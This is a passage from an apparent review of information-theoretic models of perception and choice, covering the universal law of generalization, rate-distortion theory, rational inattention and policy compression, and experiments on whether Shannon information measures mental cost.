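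This avoids the circularity altogether. It also shows that a system can follow the law without inferring anything about natural kinds, which Shepard's explanation seems to require. But JPEG is not an optimal compressor, since newer formats can store images of similar quality in smaller files. If a suboptimal system still produces the exponential curve, finding that curve in people doesn't show that they are optimal.

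### Who uses the information?

A critic of Sims's approach has raised two objections to treating perception as a channel. The first is that a signal carries information only for an observer who reads it. A climate scientist can estimate the rainfall of a past year from a tree's growth rings, but it would be strange to say that the tree processes information about rain. The critic asks who the observer is if perception is a channel from the world to a percept.

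Mutual information is a statistical relation, so one can calculate it for trees as well as brains. The bird's visual signal guides whether it attacks, but nothing comparable happens with a tree's rings. The rate also limits how useful the signal can be. If poisonous and edible butterflies produce the same signals equally often, no rule for acting on those signals can do better than ignoring them. Whatever turns the signal into behavior can therefore serve as the observer, so there is no need for a second mind inside the first.

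The other objection is that average loss depends on both the stimulus and the percept, but the organism has access only to the percept. It can't compare the two, so it seems unable to reduce the difference between them.

An animal doesn't need to compare a stimulus with its perception of it to learn from its mistakes. If a bird takes a poisonous butterfly for an edible one, it becomes ill, and the illness depends on both what the butterfly was and what the bird took it for. Such feedback can teach the bird which confusions to avoid, and natural selection can do the same over generations. The points in the loudness experiment gave the same kind of feedback. Gastpar and his coauthors remark that evolution had the opportunity to select sources and channels that suit each other in neural communication.

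This answer has limits. Few people have suffered from confusing two vibration patterns on the forearm, so selection and feedback are unlikely to have set a loss for that mistake. At most, people might carry over losses they learned from other kinds of touch. Outcomes also depend on everything between the stimulus and the action, so good overall outcomes don't guarantee that the perceptual stage is optimal.

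### Other routes to an exponential curve

Chater and Vitányi question whether identification errors are generalizations in Shepard's sense. Participants in these tasks have clear instructions to identify each stimulus and find it hard, so many of their errors are probably plain mistakes. Chater and Vitányi suspect lapses of memory more than failures to see a difference. When people struggle to see the difference, the curve is typically Gaussian instead of exponential. Sims's formula can fit either curve by changing the loss function, so the shape of the curve is poor evidence for the theory.

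Chater and Vitányi's own explanation uses a different measure of distance, the length of the shortest computer program that turns the representation of either item into the other. A photograph and its negative differ at almost every point, but they are close by this measure because a very short program converts one into the other. The probability of producing a given program by coin tosses halves with each additional bit, which gives some idea of where the exponential comes from. They prove that, for randomly chosen items, the law holds with a probability approaching one, as long as the response probabilities are computable. The result covers stories and faces as well as tones. But no general method can compute this distance, and the theorem has no term for capacity or for the loss from errors, so it can't measure how well a person is doing.

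Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, argues that such machinery is unnecessary. A perceptual scale, like a thermometer, should work equally well if its numbers are all shifted by a constant. Frank expresses this as a requirement that shifting the distance x by any amount α only multiplies the generalization curve by a constant:

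f(x + α) = κ(α) · f(x)

Applying this to very small shifts gives f′(x) = −λ · f(x), whose solution is f(x) = k · exp(−λx). If the scale combines several dimensions that can be rotated into one another, the same reasoning gives a Gaussian.

The mathematics is right, but shift invariance is a stronger requirement than the comparison with a thermometer suggests. Anyone can renumber a thermometer and rewrite a formula of any shape to match. Frank also proves that shift invariance and the exponential form imply each other, so assuming one comes close to assuming the other. His argument most weakens the use of the nine curves as evidence for efficient coding, because the exponential form alone doesn't require a capacity limit. He accepts that further assumptions can give more precise predictions. Sims's predictions about noise and penalties are of that kind, and they don't follow from shift invariance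 alone.

### Later tests of the law

Most evidence for the law came from small sets of simple stimuli. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, used photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. They analyzed 214,200 existing judgments of how similar two pictures were. They also asked 2,406 people how likely the animal in one picture was to have a made-up enzyme if the animal in the other had it. The table shows how much of the variation in the judgments each of three kinds of curve explained.

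| Judgment | Exponential | Quadratic | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, animals | 85.4% | 85.4% | 78.4% |
| Similarity, fruits | 57.5% | 56.3% | 44.1% |
| Similarity, vegetables | 64.5% | 63.3% | 50.9% |
| Shared enzyme, animals | 52.2% | 52.1% | 50.0% |
| Shared enzyme, fruits | 32.0% | 31.6% | 30.1% |
| Shared enzyme, vegetables | 20.2% | 19.2% | 18.4% |

Generalization clearly drops quickly at first and then levels off, as the law predicts. It is less clear that the curve is exactly exponential, because a quadratic curve fit almost as well and the distances were derived from the same judgments through multidimensional scaling. The results are closer to Shepard's explanation than to Sims's. Someone who thinks that a deer and a goat may share an enzyme has not mistaken one for the other, so a limit on telling them apart doesn't explain the answer.

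Alvarez, in *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, reports a similar pattern when people made up names for unfamiliar objects. The probability of giving two objects the same name fell exponentially with their dissimilarity. An earlier study, *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, used scales derived from theory, so it did not have to infer distances from behavior. It tested how bees generalize about distance and direction from a landmark and found that both followed the law.

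*Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* notes that generalization curves for fear vary in shape between people, and even within one person, which averages can hide. Suppose each member of a group generalized fully up to some distance and not at all beyond it. If the cutoffs were exponentially distributed across the group, the average would be a smooth exponential curve, though no member's own curve would have that shape. A loss function inferred from the group's pooled answers might also fail to describe any of its members.

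## Choosing under an information limit: rational inattention and policy compression

In experiments on choice, researchers pay people for each action. If people care only about the payment, the researchers know what each mistake costs and don't have to infer the loss function from the mistakes people make. Limits on information also affect choice. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, give the example of a doctor who could tailor every prescription to the patient but often settles for a treatment that works reasonably well for most people. Tailoring gets better results but requires the doctor to take in more about each patient and remember more pairings of patients with treatments.

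We can apply rate-distortion theory by treating the doctor as a channel whose input is the situation and whose output is an action. The distortion is the reward lost by not taking the best action. Psychologists call this channel a policy, written π(a | s), where s is the situation and a is the action. Its rate is the mutual information between situations and actions, which they call policy complexity. Someone who does the same thing in every situation has a policy complexity of zero.

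### From lost reward to a rule for choosing

Let Q(s, a) be the average reward for action a in situation s, and suppose that each nat of information costs 1/β units of reward. The best policy maximizes

average reward − (1/β) · I(S; A)

This is the problem already solved for the best channel, with reward in place of loss, and the same steps give

π(a | s) = P(a) · exp( β · Q(s, a) ) / Z(s)

where P(a) is how often the person takes action a across all situations, Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β takes the place of −s. Using reward instead of lost reward makes no difference, because the two add up to the best reward available in that situation, and Z(s) absorbs that amount.

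The exponential gives more weight to actions that bring high reward in the current situation, and β sets how strongly. If β is very large, the person nearly always takes the best action. If it is close to zero, the person chooses with probabilities close to P(a), whatever the situation. P(a) makes the person more likely to choose the actions they take most often overall, even in situations where those actions bring little reward. Bhui, Lai and Gershman (2021), in *Resource-rational decision making*, argue that two apparent faults may therefore be sensible under an information limit: choosing differently on different occasions when nothing has changed, and perseveration, which means repeating past actions more than their rewards justify.

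Suppose a light is green on 80% of trials and red on 20%. A person earns 1 point for pressing the left key when it is green or the right key when it is red. Pressing left every time earns 0.8 points on average and requires no information about the light. A perfect score requires 0.72 bits. The first small amount of information raises earnings the most per bit, but by no more than half a point per bit. If the penalty for information is half a point per bit or more, which corresponds to any β up to ln 4, the best policy is to ignore the light and always press left.

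At β = ln 9, each bit carries a penalty of about 0.32 points, and some attention becomes worthwhile. The best policy is right on 90% of trials and uses 0.25 bits. A person following it presses left on 98% of green trials but also on 44% of red ones. An observer might conclude that the person has a bad habit or hasn't learned the rule for red.

Without P(a) in the formula, and with β still at ln 9, the person is right 90% of the time with either light. This policy earns the same average reward but uses 0.36 bits, so the habit of favoring the left key saves about a tenth of a bit.

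A policy can satisfy the formula, with matching action frequencies, and still not minimize the total cost, although Futrell (2020) writes in *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* that any such policy does. Always pressing left satisfies the formula at every β, because an action with a frequency of zero keeps a probability of zero however large its reward. A learner who had completely stopped using the right key could therefore not start using it again by following the formula. The Blahut–Arimoto procedure avoids this problem by starting with equal frequencies.

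### Rational inattention

Economists, physicists and psychologists arrived at this formula by different routes and mean different things by it. In economics it comes from rational inattention, a theory introduced by the economist Christopher A. Sims (not the psychologist Chris R. Sims, who studied visual memory and the law of generalization). In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), he assumed that actions can depend on observations only through a channel with finite capacity, and showed that this limit can play much the same role in economic models as an explicit cost of adjusting behavior. In *Rational Inattention and Monetary Economics* (2010), he suggested that the limit could provide a unified explanation for some of the delays observed in finance and the wider economy.

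*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applies the theory to a choice from a list of options, such as a firm choosing among job candidates. The firm decides how long to interview them and what to ask, and pays λ for each unit of uncertainty it removes. It then hires the candidate who looks best. If two different findings lead to the same hire, the firm has paid to tell them apart for no benefit. At the optimum, each possible hire therefore corresponds to a single state of belief. The firm's problem then reduces to choosing a policy, which sets the probability of each hire given the candidates' true merits. The solution is the formula above, with λ equal to 1/β.

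If all the options look alike in advance, P(a) is the same for each and the formula becomes the multinomial logit, perhaps the most common model of such choices in economics. One standard justification for the logit is that people judge each payoff with a random error that follows the extreme value distribution. Matějka and McKay point out that nobody has given a clear reason why the errors should follow this distribution. Their derivation instead assumes that each bit of information a person takes in subtracts a fixed amount from the payoff.

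The rational inattention model also avoids a well-known problem with the standard logit model. Suppose a commuter takes the train half the time and the bus half the time, and the company adds a second, identical bus. The logit model gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the probability of taking a bus rises to two thirds. A rationally inattentive commuter who knows that the buses are the same still takes a bus half the time.

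More surprisingly, a new option can make an old one more popular. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely. An afternoon in a café is worth 0.6 points in any weather, and a visit to the museum is worth 1 point if it rains and nothing if it is sunny. If each bit of information about the weather reduces the payoff by about 1.4 points, the best policy is to go to the café without checking the forecast. Now add a trip to the beach, worth 3 points in the sun and −3 in the rain. Learning something about the weather becomes worthwhile, and someone who then expects rain does better at the museum than at the café. The probability of choosing the museum rises from zero to 57%, and the café is never chosen. Models in which people choose according to fixed payoffs plus random errors cannot produce this effect.

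Matějka and McKay describe the resulting choices but not the thinking behind them. In their model, P(a) is higher for actions that looked good based on the person's beliefs before investigating, even if the person has never taken them.

### A cost for changing course

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from physics. Confining a gas molecule to a smaller part of a box takes work, and the work grows with the logarithm of the reduction in volume. They treat a decision in a similar way, as a change from an initial spread of possible actions to a narrower one, and they make three assumptions about what the change costs:

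- The cost of narrowing the possibilities depends only on the probability of what is left.
- Narrowing them in two steps costs the same as doing it in one.
- The less probable the result, the more it costs to reach.

Only a logarithm meets all three conditions. Narrowing eight equally likely options to one costs 3 units if halving the options costs 1, whether the person does it at once or in three halvings. The best trade between utility and this cost then gives

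p(x) = p₀(x) · exp( β · U(x) ) / Z

where p₀ is the person's initial behavior and U is the utility of each option.

This has the same form as the policy formula, but p₀ is given in advance, while P(a) depends on the policy itself. Bhandari (2026) explains in *Choice at Finite Capacity* that the version with p₀ suits a single decision, where the penalty is the distance from a default. The version with P(a) suits someone who faces many situations and whose default is their own average behavior. For the lights, a fixed default of half left and half right predicts that a person with β = ln 4 chooses correctly 80% of the time with each color. If the default adapts to the task, the model predicts that a person with the same β ignores the light.

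The first of the three assumptions is the most questionable. It implies that two ways of narrowing eight options to one are equally demanding, even if one takes a glance and the other takes an hour of arithmetic. Ortega and Braun leave it to future work to relate their account to the time and memory that algorithms need.

They do offer one way to interpret β as a quantity of computation. Suppose someone draws options at random, keeps the best one so far and stops when time runs out. More draws improve the choice, as a higher β does, and the person never has to reason about their own limits, which avoids an endless regress of deciding how to decide. Ortega and Braun prove that the difference between this rule and the formula shrinks exponentially as the number of draws grows. But the two are bound to agree eventually, because both end up nearly always choosing the best option, and they can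 differ when the search is short. With two equally common options that are one point apart, a person who draws twice picks the better one 75% of the time, while the formula with β = 2 gives it a probability of 88%.

### Pressing the usual key

Psychologists call their version policy compression. Naftali Tishby and his collaborators developed the mathematics, and *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) reports experiments designed to test the theory. Here P(a) represents habit, so someone with limited capacity should favor the action they take most often in the task, even when it isn't the best one.

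Lai and Gershman had 200 people do three tasks online. In each task, they saw one of three pictures at a time and learned which of three keys to press for a reward.

In one condition of the first task, one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others, so its correct key became the most common action. When people made a mistake on one of the rarer pictures, they pressed this key more often than the other wrong key, although both earned equally little reward. The preference was small, at 0.25 standard deviations for one rare picture and 0.15 for the other.

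In the second task, one key was correct for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second correct key. People preferred the shared key for these two pictures, although the second key was rewarded just as reliably. This preference was somewhat stronger (0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations). People earned more and used less complex policies than in a condition where every picture had its own key.

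The third task tested the effect of time pressure. If the brain stores each situation as a string of bits and reads the bits at a constant rate, complex policies take longer to carry out. When Lai and Gershman cut the time limit from two seconds to one, people's policies became less complex. They also more often responded to the one picture that had its own key by pressing the key the other two shared.

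The results count against two rival models, one using ordinary reward learning and the other adding working memory. Both learn about each picture separately, so neither predicts a preference between two equally good keys. But people might also favor a frequent key simply because they have practiced the movement, and Lai and Gershman accept that such habits may contribute. They also found that in the first two tasks, people with simple policies gained more from the change in conditions if they more strongly preferred the common key. Habit could explain this too, because pressing a common key increases reward in these tasks whatever the reason. The theory more distinctively predicts that people will earn the most reward possible at their level of policy complexity, but most participants earned less.

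A fixed capacity also leaves less for each picture when there are more pictures to learn, so the bias toward common actions should grow. Lai and Gershman tested this with data from an earlier study of 40 people. The bias was present at every set size (the number of pictures), but it grew only slightly, and perhaps not steadily, as set size increased. The test is weak because the earlier study was designed for another purpose.

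### Pauses, more pictures and bigger rewards

Liu and colleagues argue that people choose how complex to make their policies by weighing reward against time and mental effort. If capacity were fixed instead, people would use the same number of bits in every task that needed at least that many.

Longer pauses between trials should lead people to use more complex policies. For example, suppose a quick response takes half a second and earns 0.5 points on average, while a careful one takes a full second and earns 0.7. With no pause between trials, quick responses earn 1 point per second and careful ones earn 0.7. With a two-second pause after each response, quick responses earn 0.20 points per second and careful ones earn 0.23.

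Liu and colleagues tested this and two related predictions in four experiments in which people learned which key to press for each picture:

- In the first, 97 people had pauses of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds between trials.
- In the second, 99 people learned 2, 4 or 6 pictures.
- In the third, 153 people learned 2, 6 or 7 pictures.
- In the fourth, 119 people usually earned either 2.5 cents or 0.025 cents for a correct answer, depending on the block of trials.

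Policy complexity rose with longer pauses, more pictures and larger rewards, as predicted. People earned nearly as much as possible at the complexity they chose. But their policies were consistently simpler than those that would have earned the most money per second, which suggests that people avoid complexity for reasons besides the time it takes.

Liu and colleagues then compared three models of this mental cost. The first assumes there is none, the second assumes it rises in proportion to policy complexity, and the third includes a squared term as well, so each additional bit can add more to it than the last. The table shows how well each model predicted people's policy complexity; higher scores are better.

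| Experiment | No mental cost | Proportional cost | Cost with a squared term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: pauses | −403.7 | 133.9 | 161.8 |
| 2: up to 6 pictures | −417.6 | −141.6 | −104.8 |
| 3: up to 7 pictures | −862.0 | −256.3 | −222.4 |
| 4: reward size | −520.4 | −276.1 | −149.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from including a mental cost at all, which raises the scores by 244 to 606 points. Letting the cost rise faster than complexity adds 28 to 37 points in the first three experiments and 127 in the fourth. The fourth result is the least secure because it depends on an assumption about how people valued the reward. In the low-reward block, trying hard earned less than a cent more than not trying at all, so someone who cared only about money should have made no effort. People made an effort anyway. To fit their behavior, Liu and colleagues assumed, ad hoc by their own description, that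 a correct answer in this block felt worth 75% as much as one in the high-reward block, although it paid a hundredth as much.

The simple policies may also reflect incomplete learning. People who haven't fully learned which key goes with which picture will have less complex policies than the optimum, even if complexity carries no penalty. The effects of pauses and rewards suggest that people have some control over the complexity of their policies, but they don't show that the whole shortfall is a choice.

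If the cost does accelerate, the formula for the best policy still holds, because the policy that earns the most at a given complexity doesn't depend on what that complexity costs. But the cost does affect how complex a policy people choose. In rational inattention each bit has the same cost, while with an accelerating cost each additional bit costs more than the last, so β depends on the policy too. Economists have also run experiments to test whether the cost per bit is constant. As in the effort model of visual memory, people may also stop well short of any hard limit, which makes capacity difficult to measure. In the third experiment, policy complexity was still rising between six pictures and seven.

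### Deciding what is worth learning

So far the person has known, or been able to learn, the reward for each action. In a new environment they must also decide how much to find out. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* points out that models that limit only the policy provide no principled way to decide when to explore. Arumugam and colleagues apply rate-distortion theory to this problem, mainly for artificial learners.

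Thompson sampling is a standard method for choosing among options with unknown average payouts, such as a row of slot machines. The learner draws one plausible set of payouts from its current beliefs, plays the machine that would be best if those payouts were true, and updates its beliefs. Because the method always targets the best machine, a learner facing thousands of machines can spend a very long time trying new ones, even when a nearly-best machine would be much easier to find.

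Arumugam and colleagues let the learner aim for a nearly-best machine instead. The source is now the unknown environment, as the learner's beliefs describe it, and the output is a target action. The loss is the squared difference between the target's average payout and that of the best machine. The rate-distortion function then gives the fewest bits the learner must acquire about the environment to find a target with an average loss of at most D. If there are K machines with average payouts between 0 and 1, the expected total shortfall over T plays, called the regret, is at most

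√( ½ · K · T · R(D) ) + T · √D

with R(D) in nats. The first term limits the cost of learning the target, and the second limits the cost of settling for something less than the best.

Suppose there are 1,000 machines, each equally likely to be the best, and 10,000 plays. Identifying the best machine takes 6.9 nats, and the formula limits regret to about 5,900. If accepting a typical shortfall of 0.01 per play reduced the information needed to 1 nat, the limit would fall to about 2,300. Over 100 million plays, however, accepting the shortfall would give the higher limit, about 1.2 million compared with 590,000. The first term, which depends on the information needed, grows with the square root of the number of plays, while the second, the accepted shortfall, grows in direct proportion to it, so the amount worth learning depends on how long the learner will use the knowledge.

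These are upper limits, so a lower limit doesn't guarantee a better result. But in simulations with ten machines, some learners that gave moderate weight to simplicity approached the best choices faster than Thompson sampling. Learners that gave it too much weight kept losing reward at a steady rate.

### The work of finding the policy

A simulation by Arumugam and colleagues shows what these models leave out. The learner had three options with expected payouts of −1, 0 and 1 and was uncertain about each. When the penalty on using information was small, it explored as Thompson sampling does. With a moderate penalty, it settled on the option with the highest expected payout. With a very large penalty, it chose almost at random, according to Arumugam and colleagues because the penalty had become too large for it to use information.

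But random choice can't be optimal here, because always taking the option with the highest expected payout also has a policy complexity of zero and earns 1 on average instead of 0. The calculation probably stopped too soon. It starts with equal frequencies for all three options, and under the largest complexity penalty in the simulation, each round changes the odds between neighboring options by only about 0.01%. The model penalizes the bits in the finished policy but not the rounds of calculation needed to find it.

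Policy complexity doesn't measure how much calculation a choice requires. Someone who presses one key for prime numbers and another for all the rest has a policy complexity of at most 1 bit, whether the numbers have two digits or two hundred, though the longer numbers take far more calculation to check. Recalling a different key for each of seven pictures can take 2.8 bits but hardly any calculation. Lai and Gershman distinguish policy complexity from computational complexity, the number of operations an algorithm needs, and from statistical complexity, the amount of data needed to learn a policy. Limiting one of these doesn't limit the other two.

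They also note that the Blahut–Arimoto procedure becomes infeasible when there are many situations, because each round has to average over all of them. Their model instead learns by trial and error. After each action, it compares the reward with how far the action departed from its usual behavior, and adjusts its tendencies accordingly. This is a plausible way for a brain to approach the best policy without calculating it, but it takes time, and the penalty doesn't account for the work of learning. Liu and colleagues assume that people use the best policy available at their chosen complexity, and leave how people find it to future research.

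The omission may not matter much for simple tasks with a few pictures and plenty of practice, but it matters more for the doctor. One doctor could copy a policy from a printed guideline, while another could work out an equally complex policy over years of reading clinical trials. A standard based on policy complexity alone would treat the two as having done the same amount of mental work.

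## Whether Shannon information measures mental cost

The models of choice just described subtract from a person's reward an amount proportional to the mutual information between situations and actions. They can serve as a standard only if this penalty tracks the mental resources people use when they look, remember and think. Otherwise, someone who makes excellent use of their time could seem wasteful because they use many bits.

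Bits are a good measure to start with. Shannon proved that, with good enough coding, the number of signals needed to send a long run of messages is proportional to the information in them. The result holds for any physical machinery, which is useful when nobody knows how the brain's machinery works. Bits also keep the mathematics simple, since the model has only one adjustable number, the penalty per bit.

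Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, say it is not obvious that theorems from communications engineering justify using mutual information as the cost of attention. One reason for doubt is that the theorems concern an encoder that already has its message. A person looking at a screen has to find out what is there, and that may be most of the mental work. Finding out for certain which of two equally common pictures is on the screen yields 1 bit. If one of them appears 90% of the time, the same inspection yields only 0.47 bits on average. An efficient code could use a shorter signal for the common picture, but the person would still have to inspect the screen just as carefully to know which signal to use.

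### States that pay the same

The Shannon cost also implies a prediction about behavior that other costs don't share. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call it invariance under compression. It follows from the formula for the best policy, in which the situation affects choices only through the reward for each action. So if each action's reward is the same in two situations, people should choose each action as often in one as in the other, however different the situations look.

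Suppose a screen shows 100 balls, of which 49, 50, 51 or 52 are red, all equally likely. A person earns $10 for saying correctly whether more than 50 are red. Someone who is right 80% of the time on every screen uses 0.28 bits of information. Someone who is right 90% of the time with 49 or 52 red balls, but only 70% of the time with 50 or 51, earns the same on average but uses 0.32 bits. The second person's answers also reveal something about whether the count was close to the boundary, and that extra information doesn't raise earnings. With a Shannon cost, the best policy is equally accurate on all four screens.

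Merging the two screens with more than 50 red balls into one state would not change the prediction, which explains the word "compression". Caplin and colleagues call the result "an ideal form of attention-constrained choice", because the person spends attention only on distinctions that affect the payoff. According to Dean's summary of the 2022 journal version, two conditions together single out the Shannon cost. The first is that only payoffs matter. Under the second, called locally invariant posteriors, someone who is 80% sure of being right when they choose, with two states equally likely, should still be 80% sure after one state becomes somewhat more common.

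### Red and blue balls

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) tested these predictions in four experiments with students. Each screen showed 100 red and blue balls, and participants knew in advance how likely each number of red balls was. There was no time limit, so anyone could answer correctly every time by counting, and a few people did. Participants also had to stay until everyone had finished, so hurrying did not let them leave sooner. Their mistakes therefore reflect unwillingness to make the effort more than inability.

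The first experiment tested the general idea that people choose how much to find out. Each screen had either 49 or 51 red balls. Each point earned added a percentage point to the chance of winning $20. A safe option always gave 50 points. A second option gave slightly more with 51 red balls and less with 49, for example 55 and 40, so it was hardly worth counting to choose between them. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that gave 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. Counting was now worthwhile, and anyone who found 51 red balls did best with the second option. On screens with 51 red balls, people chose the second option 55.6% of the time, up from 28.3% before the third was added.

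The museum in the earlier example fits this pattern, since it became more popular once a trip to the beach was possible. If people's perception had a fixed blur, or their tastes varied at random, a new option could only take choices away from the old ones. Only 28 people took part, split across four versions of the payoffs, and the increase was small in one version. Still, the overall effect was large and in the predicted direction.

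In the second experiment, 52 people saw 49 or 51 red balls and earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points for a correct answer, this time toward a $40 prize. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest stake to 75% at the highest. This counts against a fixed capacity, because people already at their limit could not have improved. It fits the general theory of rational inattention, whose only assumption is that people weigh the benefits of information against some cost. In this task, the theory requires that people use whatever they learn sensibly and don't become less accurate as the stakes rise. No significant violation of either requirement appeared in 81% of participants, but the test is lenient because someone who guessed on every screen would usually pass.

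The Shannon cost implies a much larger improvement, because it makes the logarithm of the odds of being right grow in proportion to the reward. If 5 points are enough to produce 67% accuracy, or odds of about 2 to 1, then 95 points should reduce errors to fewer than two in a million. People were still wrong a quarter of the time.

Averages can exaggerate this failure. If some people count every ball and others always guess, the group's average will hardly respond to incentives, whatever the members' costs. Dean and Neligh therefore compared each person's performance across pairs of stakes. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly weaker response than the Shannon cost predicts, and only 8 a significantly stronger one. Variation in difficulty from screen to screen could also weaken a person's response, but Dean and Neligh argue that this variation should be small with 100 randomly placed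 balls.

People may respond weakly to incentives because they misjudge how much attention costs them, rather than because of the shape of the cost. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, found that demand for aids to attention, such as reminders, rose with the stakes, but by less than it should have if people judged their own attention costs correctly. Such misjudgment, which may persist even after experience and feedback, would be a problem for the general theory as well as for the Shannon cost.

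The third experiment changed how common the two states were, and the results were mixed. Suppose the two states are equally likely and someone is 70% sure when they choose "mostly blue". If "mostly blue" then becomes the right answer 75% of the time, they should stop looking and always choose it. Among people whose earlier confidence was clearly below the new frequency, 33% to 46% did so, compared with 3% to 14% of the rest. Those who should have kept looking were about as sure as before in five of six comparisons.

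The fourth experiment tested whether accuracy depends only on payoffs. The number of red balls took as many as 20 values around 50. The 23 participants earned $10 for saying which side of 50 it was on. If mental cost followed Shannon information, accuracy would be the same with 51 red balls as with 60. Instead, it rose by about three percentage points for each ball farther from 50. Dewan and Neligh (2020), who also had people count dots without time pressure, found violations of the same prediction in a different task.

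The journal version of the four experiments, Dean and Neligh (2023), also concludes that people adjust their attention as rational inattention predicts, but not as they would if the cost of attention were proportional to Shannon information.

### Charging more for close calls

Hébert and Woodford's repair keeps the idea of paying for information but makes the penalty depend on which states the person has to tell apart. They divide the possible states into overlapping groups, called neighborhoods, whose members resemble one another. The total cost is

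K = Σ κᵢ · P(Xᵢ) · I(state; signal | Xᵢ)

where P(Xᵢ) is the probability that the state belongs to neighborhood Xᵢ, the last factor is the information that the signal gives about the state within that neighborhood, and κᵢ is the penalty per unit of it. If all the states form a single neighborhood, this is the ordinary Shannon cost.

For the screens with 49 to 52 red balls, each pair of adjacent numbers can form a neighborhood. The person who is right 80% of the time on every screen distinguishes only 50 from 51, and their answers contain 0.28 bits about that pair. The pair has a probability of one half, so their total is 0.14. The person who is right 90% of the time on the outer screens and 70% on the inner ones distinguishes all three pairs, but none of them sharply, and their total is 0.11. This reverses the ranking by Shannon information, because the total is lower when the chance of each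 answer changes gradually across the screens than when it jumps at the boundary.

Psychologists have long observed that people's responses change gradually. When people judge whether a stimulus is above or below some threshold, the proportion of "above" answers rises along a smooth S-shaped curve, even if the payoff jumps at the threshold. Hébert and Woodford describe a classic experiment with a similar result for written numbers, in which people quickly judged whether a two-digit number was larger or smaller than a threshold such as 65. They were slower and made more mistakes when the number was close to the threshold, and the first digit alone did not explain the effect.

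The choice of cost can also change predictions about groups. In a model of a bank run, each depositor wants to withdraw only if enough others will. When depositors learn about the bank's finances under a Shannon cost, the chance that each withdraws can jump at a threshold, and many thresholds are self-fulfilling. A neighborhood cost smooths out the jump, which leaves a single outcome.

*Rational Inattention Lecture 5* (Dean, 2022) compares several cost functions on the experiments that vary the stakes and the distance from 50. The fitted models used one neighborhood for all the states and one for each adjacent pair. Two of them also let the cost respond differently to stakes, either by raising the information to a power or by replacing Shannon's entropy with a more flexible measure of uncertainty. The scores penalize extra parameters, and lower is better.

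| Cost | Stakes | Distance | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 379 | 485 | 1,689 |
| Neighborhoods | 379 | 326 | 738 |
| Neighborhoods, raised to a power | 55 | 334 | 447 |
| Neighborhoods, flexible entropy | 56 | 334 | 421 |

Adding neighborhoods greatly improves the fit to the effect of distance, but it can't improve the fit to the stakes experiment alone, which had only two states. Explaining the response to stakes requires a different change to the model. When the power model is fitted to both experiments, the cost rises roughly with the square of the information, much as Liu and colleagues found for policy complexity. These models were chosen after the failures were known, so their success in fitting these data doesn't show that they will predict new data.

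### Is similarity in the cost or in the loss?

Psychologists who use rate-distortion theory usually keep the Shannon cost and account for similarity in the loss function. In Sims's account of generalization, for example, people confuse similar tones more often because those confusions matter less to them. One could defend the Shannon cost here in the same way. People might feel that reporting 50 or fewer red balls is a worse mistake when there are 60 than when there are 51, even though both mistakes forfeit the same $10.

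A single table of errors can't show which account is right, because almost any pattern of errors is optimal under some loss function. But the two accounts make different predictions about what happens when the stakes change. Suppose people are right 75% of the time on the inner screens (50 or 51 red balls) and 90% of the time on the outer ones (49 or 52), which are odds of 3 to 1 and 9 to 1. Now suppose the prize is raised until accuracy on the inner screens also reaches 90%, or odds of 9 to 1.

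If similarity is in the loss and each bit has the same penalty as before, the larger prize triples the odds on every screen. The outer screens then reach 27 to 1, with errors on 3.6% of trials. If similarity is in the cost, with a penalty only on telling adjacent numbers apart, the best policy always makes the outer odds the square of the inner ones. The outer screens then reach 81 to 1, with errors on 1.2% of trials. If the penalty rose with each extra bit, the loss account's prediction would be even further from the cost account's. The two would agree only if the extra loss from a large mistake grew in proportion to the prize, which would be strange when the prize is the same for every screen.

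Dean and Neligh varied the stakes with only two states, and varied the distance from 50 with only one level of stakes. Their experiments therefore can't distinguish between the accounts, but an experiment that varied both at once could.

Another test would use the same screens but ask people whether the number of red balls is odd or even. A perfect answer still takes 1 bit, but it now requires telling apart three adjacent pairs instead of one. At the original prize, the cost account predicts that average accuracy would fall to about 64%. On the loss account, each screen should be about as hard as the inner screens were before, with 75% accuracy, because every screen is now one ball away from the other answer.

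A third possible explanation is noise in the eye, which Sims and colleagues used in their model of memory for arrows. Such noise would make 50 harder to tell from 51 than from 60, without any special cost or loss. But fixed noise would also limit accuracy however large the prize, and some participants reached near-perfect accuracy by counting.

How efficient people appear also depends on how the standard treats similarity. If Shannon information is the only cost and money the only payoff, the person with uneven accuracy wastes about a seventh of their bits. If similarity is included in the cost or the loss, the same answers may be the best possible. A cost estimated from one task and tested on another would support that conclusion, but a loss fitted to the answers themselves would not.

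### Older doubts about bits

Psychologists had a similar argument decades ago. Nelson, in *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, recounts how early applications of information theory to patterns, proportions and reaction times dwindled within a couple of decades. In a 2003 article, the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce attributed this partly to the difficulty of connecting uncertainty with how good or bad the outcomes are. He also objected that the elements of choice in information theory are neutral and have no internal structure. The theory treats 50, 51 and 60 as three different labels and does not represent 50 as closer to 51 than to 60.

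Dean and Neligh's fourth experiment shows that Luce's second objection matters in practice. Rate-distortion theory can represent structure and good and bad outcomes in the loss function, but the Shannon cost is still neutral, as Luce said. UC Irvine School of Social Sciences' *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?* revisits his argument through "grounded meaning representations", according to its subtitle. If these tie symbols to the things they stand for, they could supply some of the missing structure, but they would change what the symbols represent and leave the Shannon cost of a bit the same.

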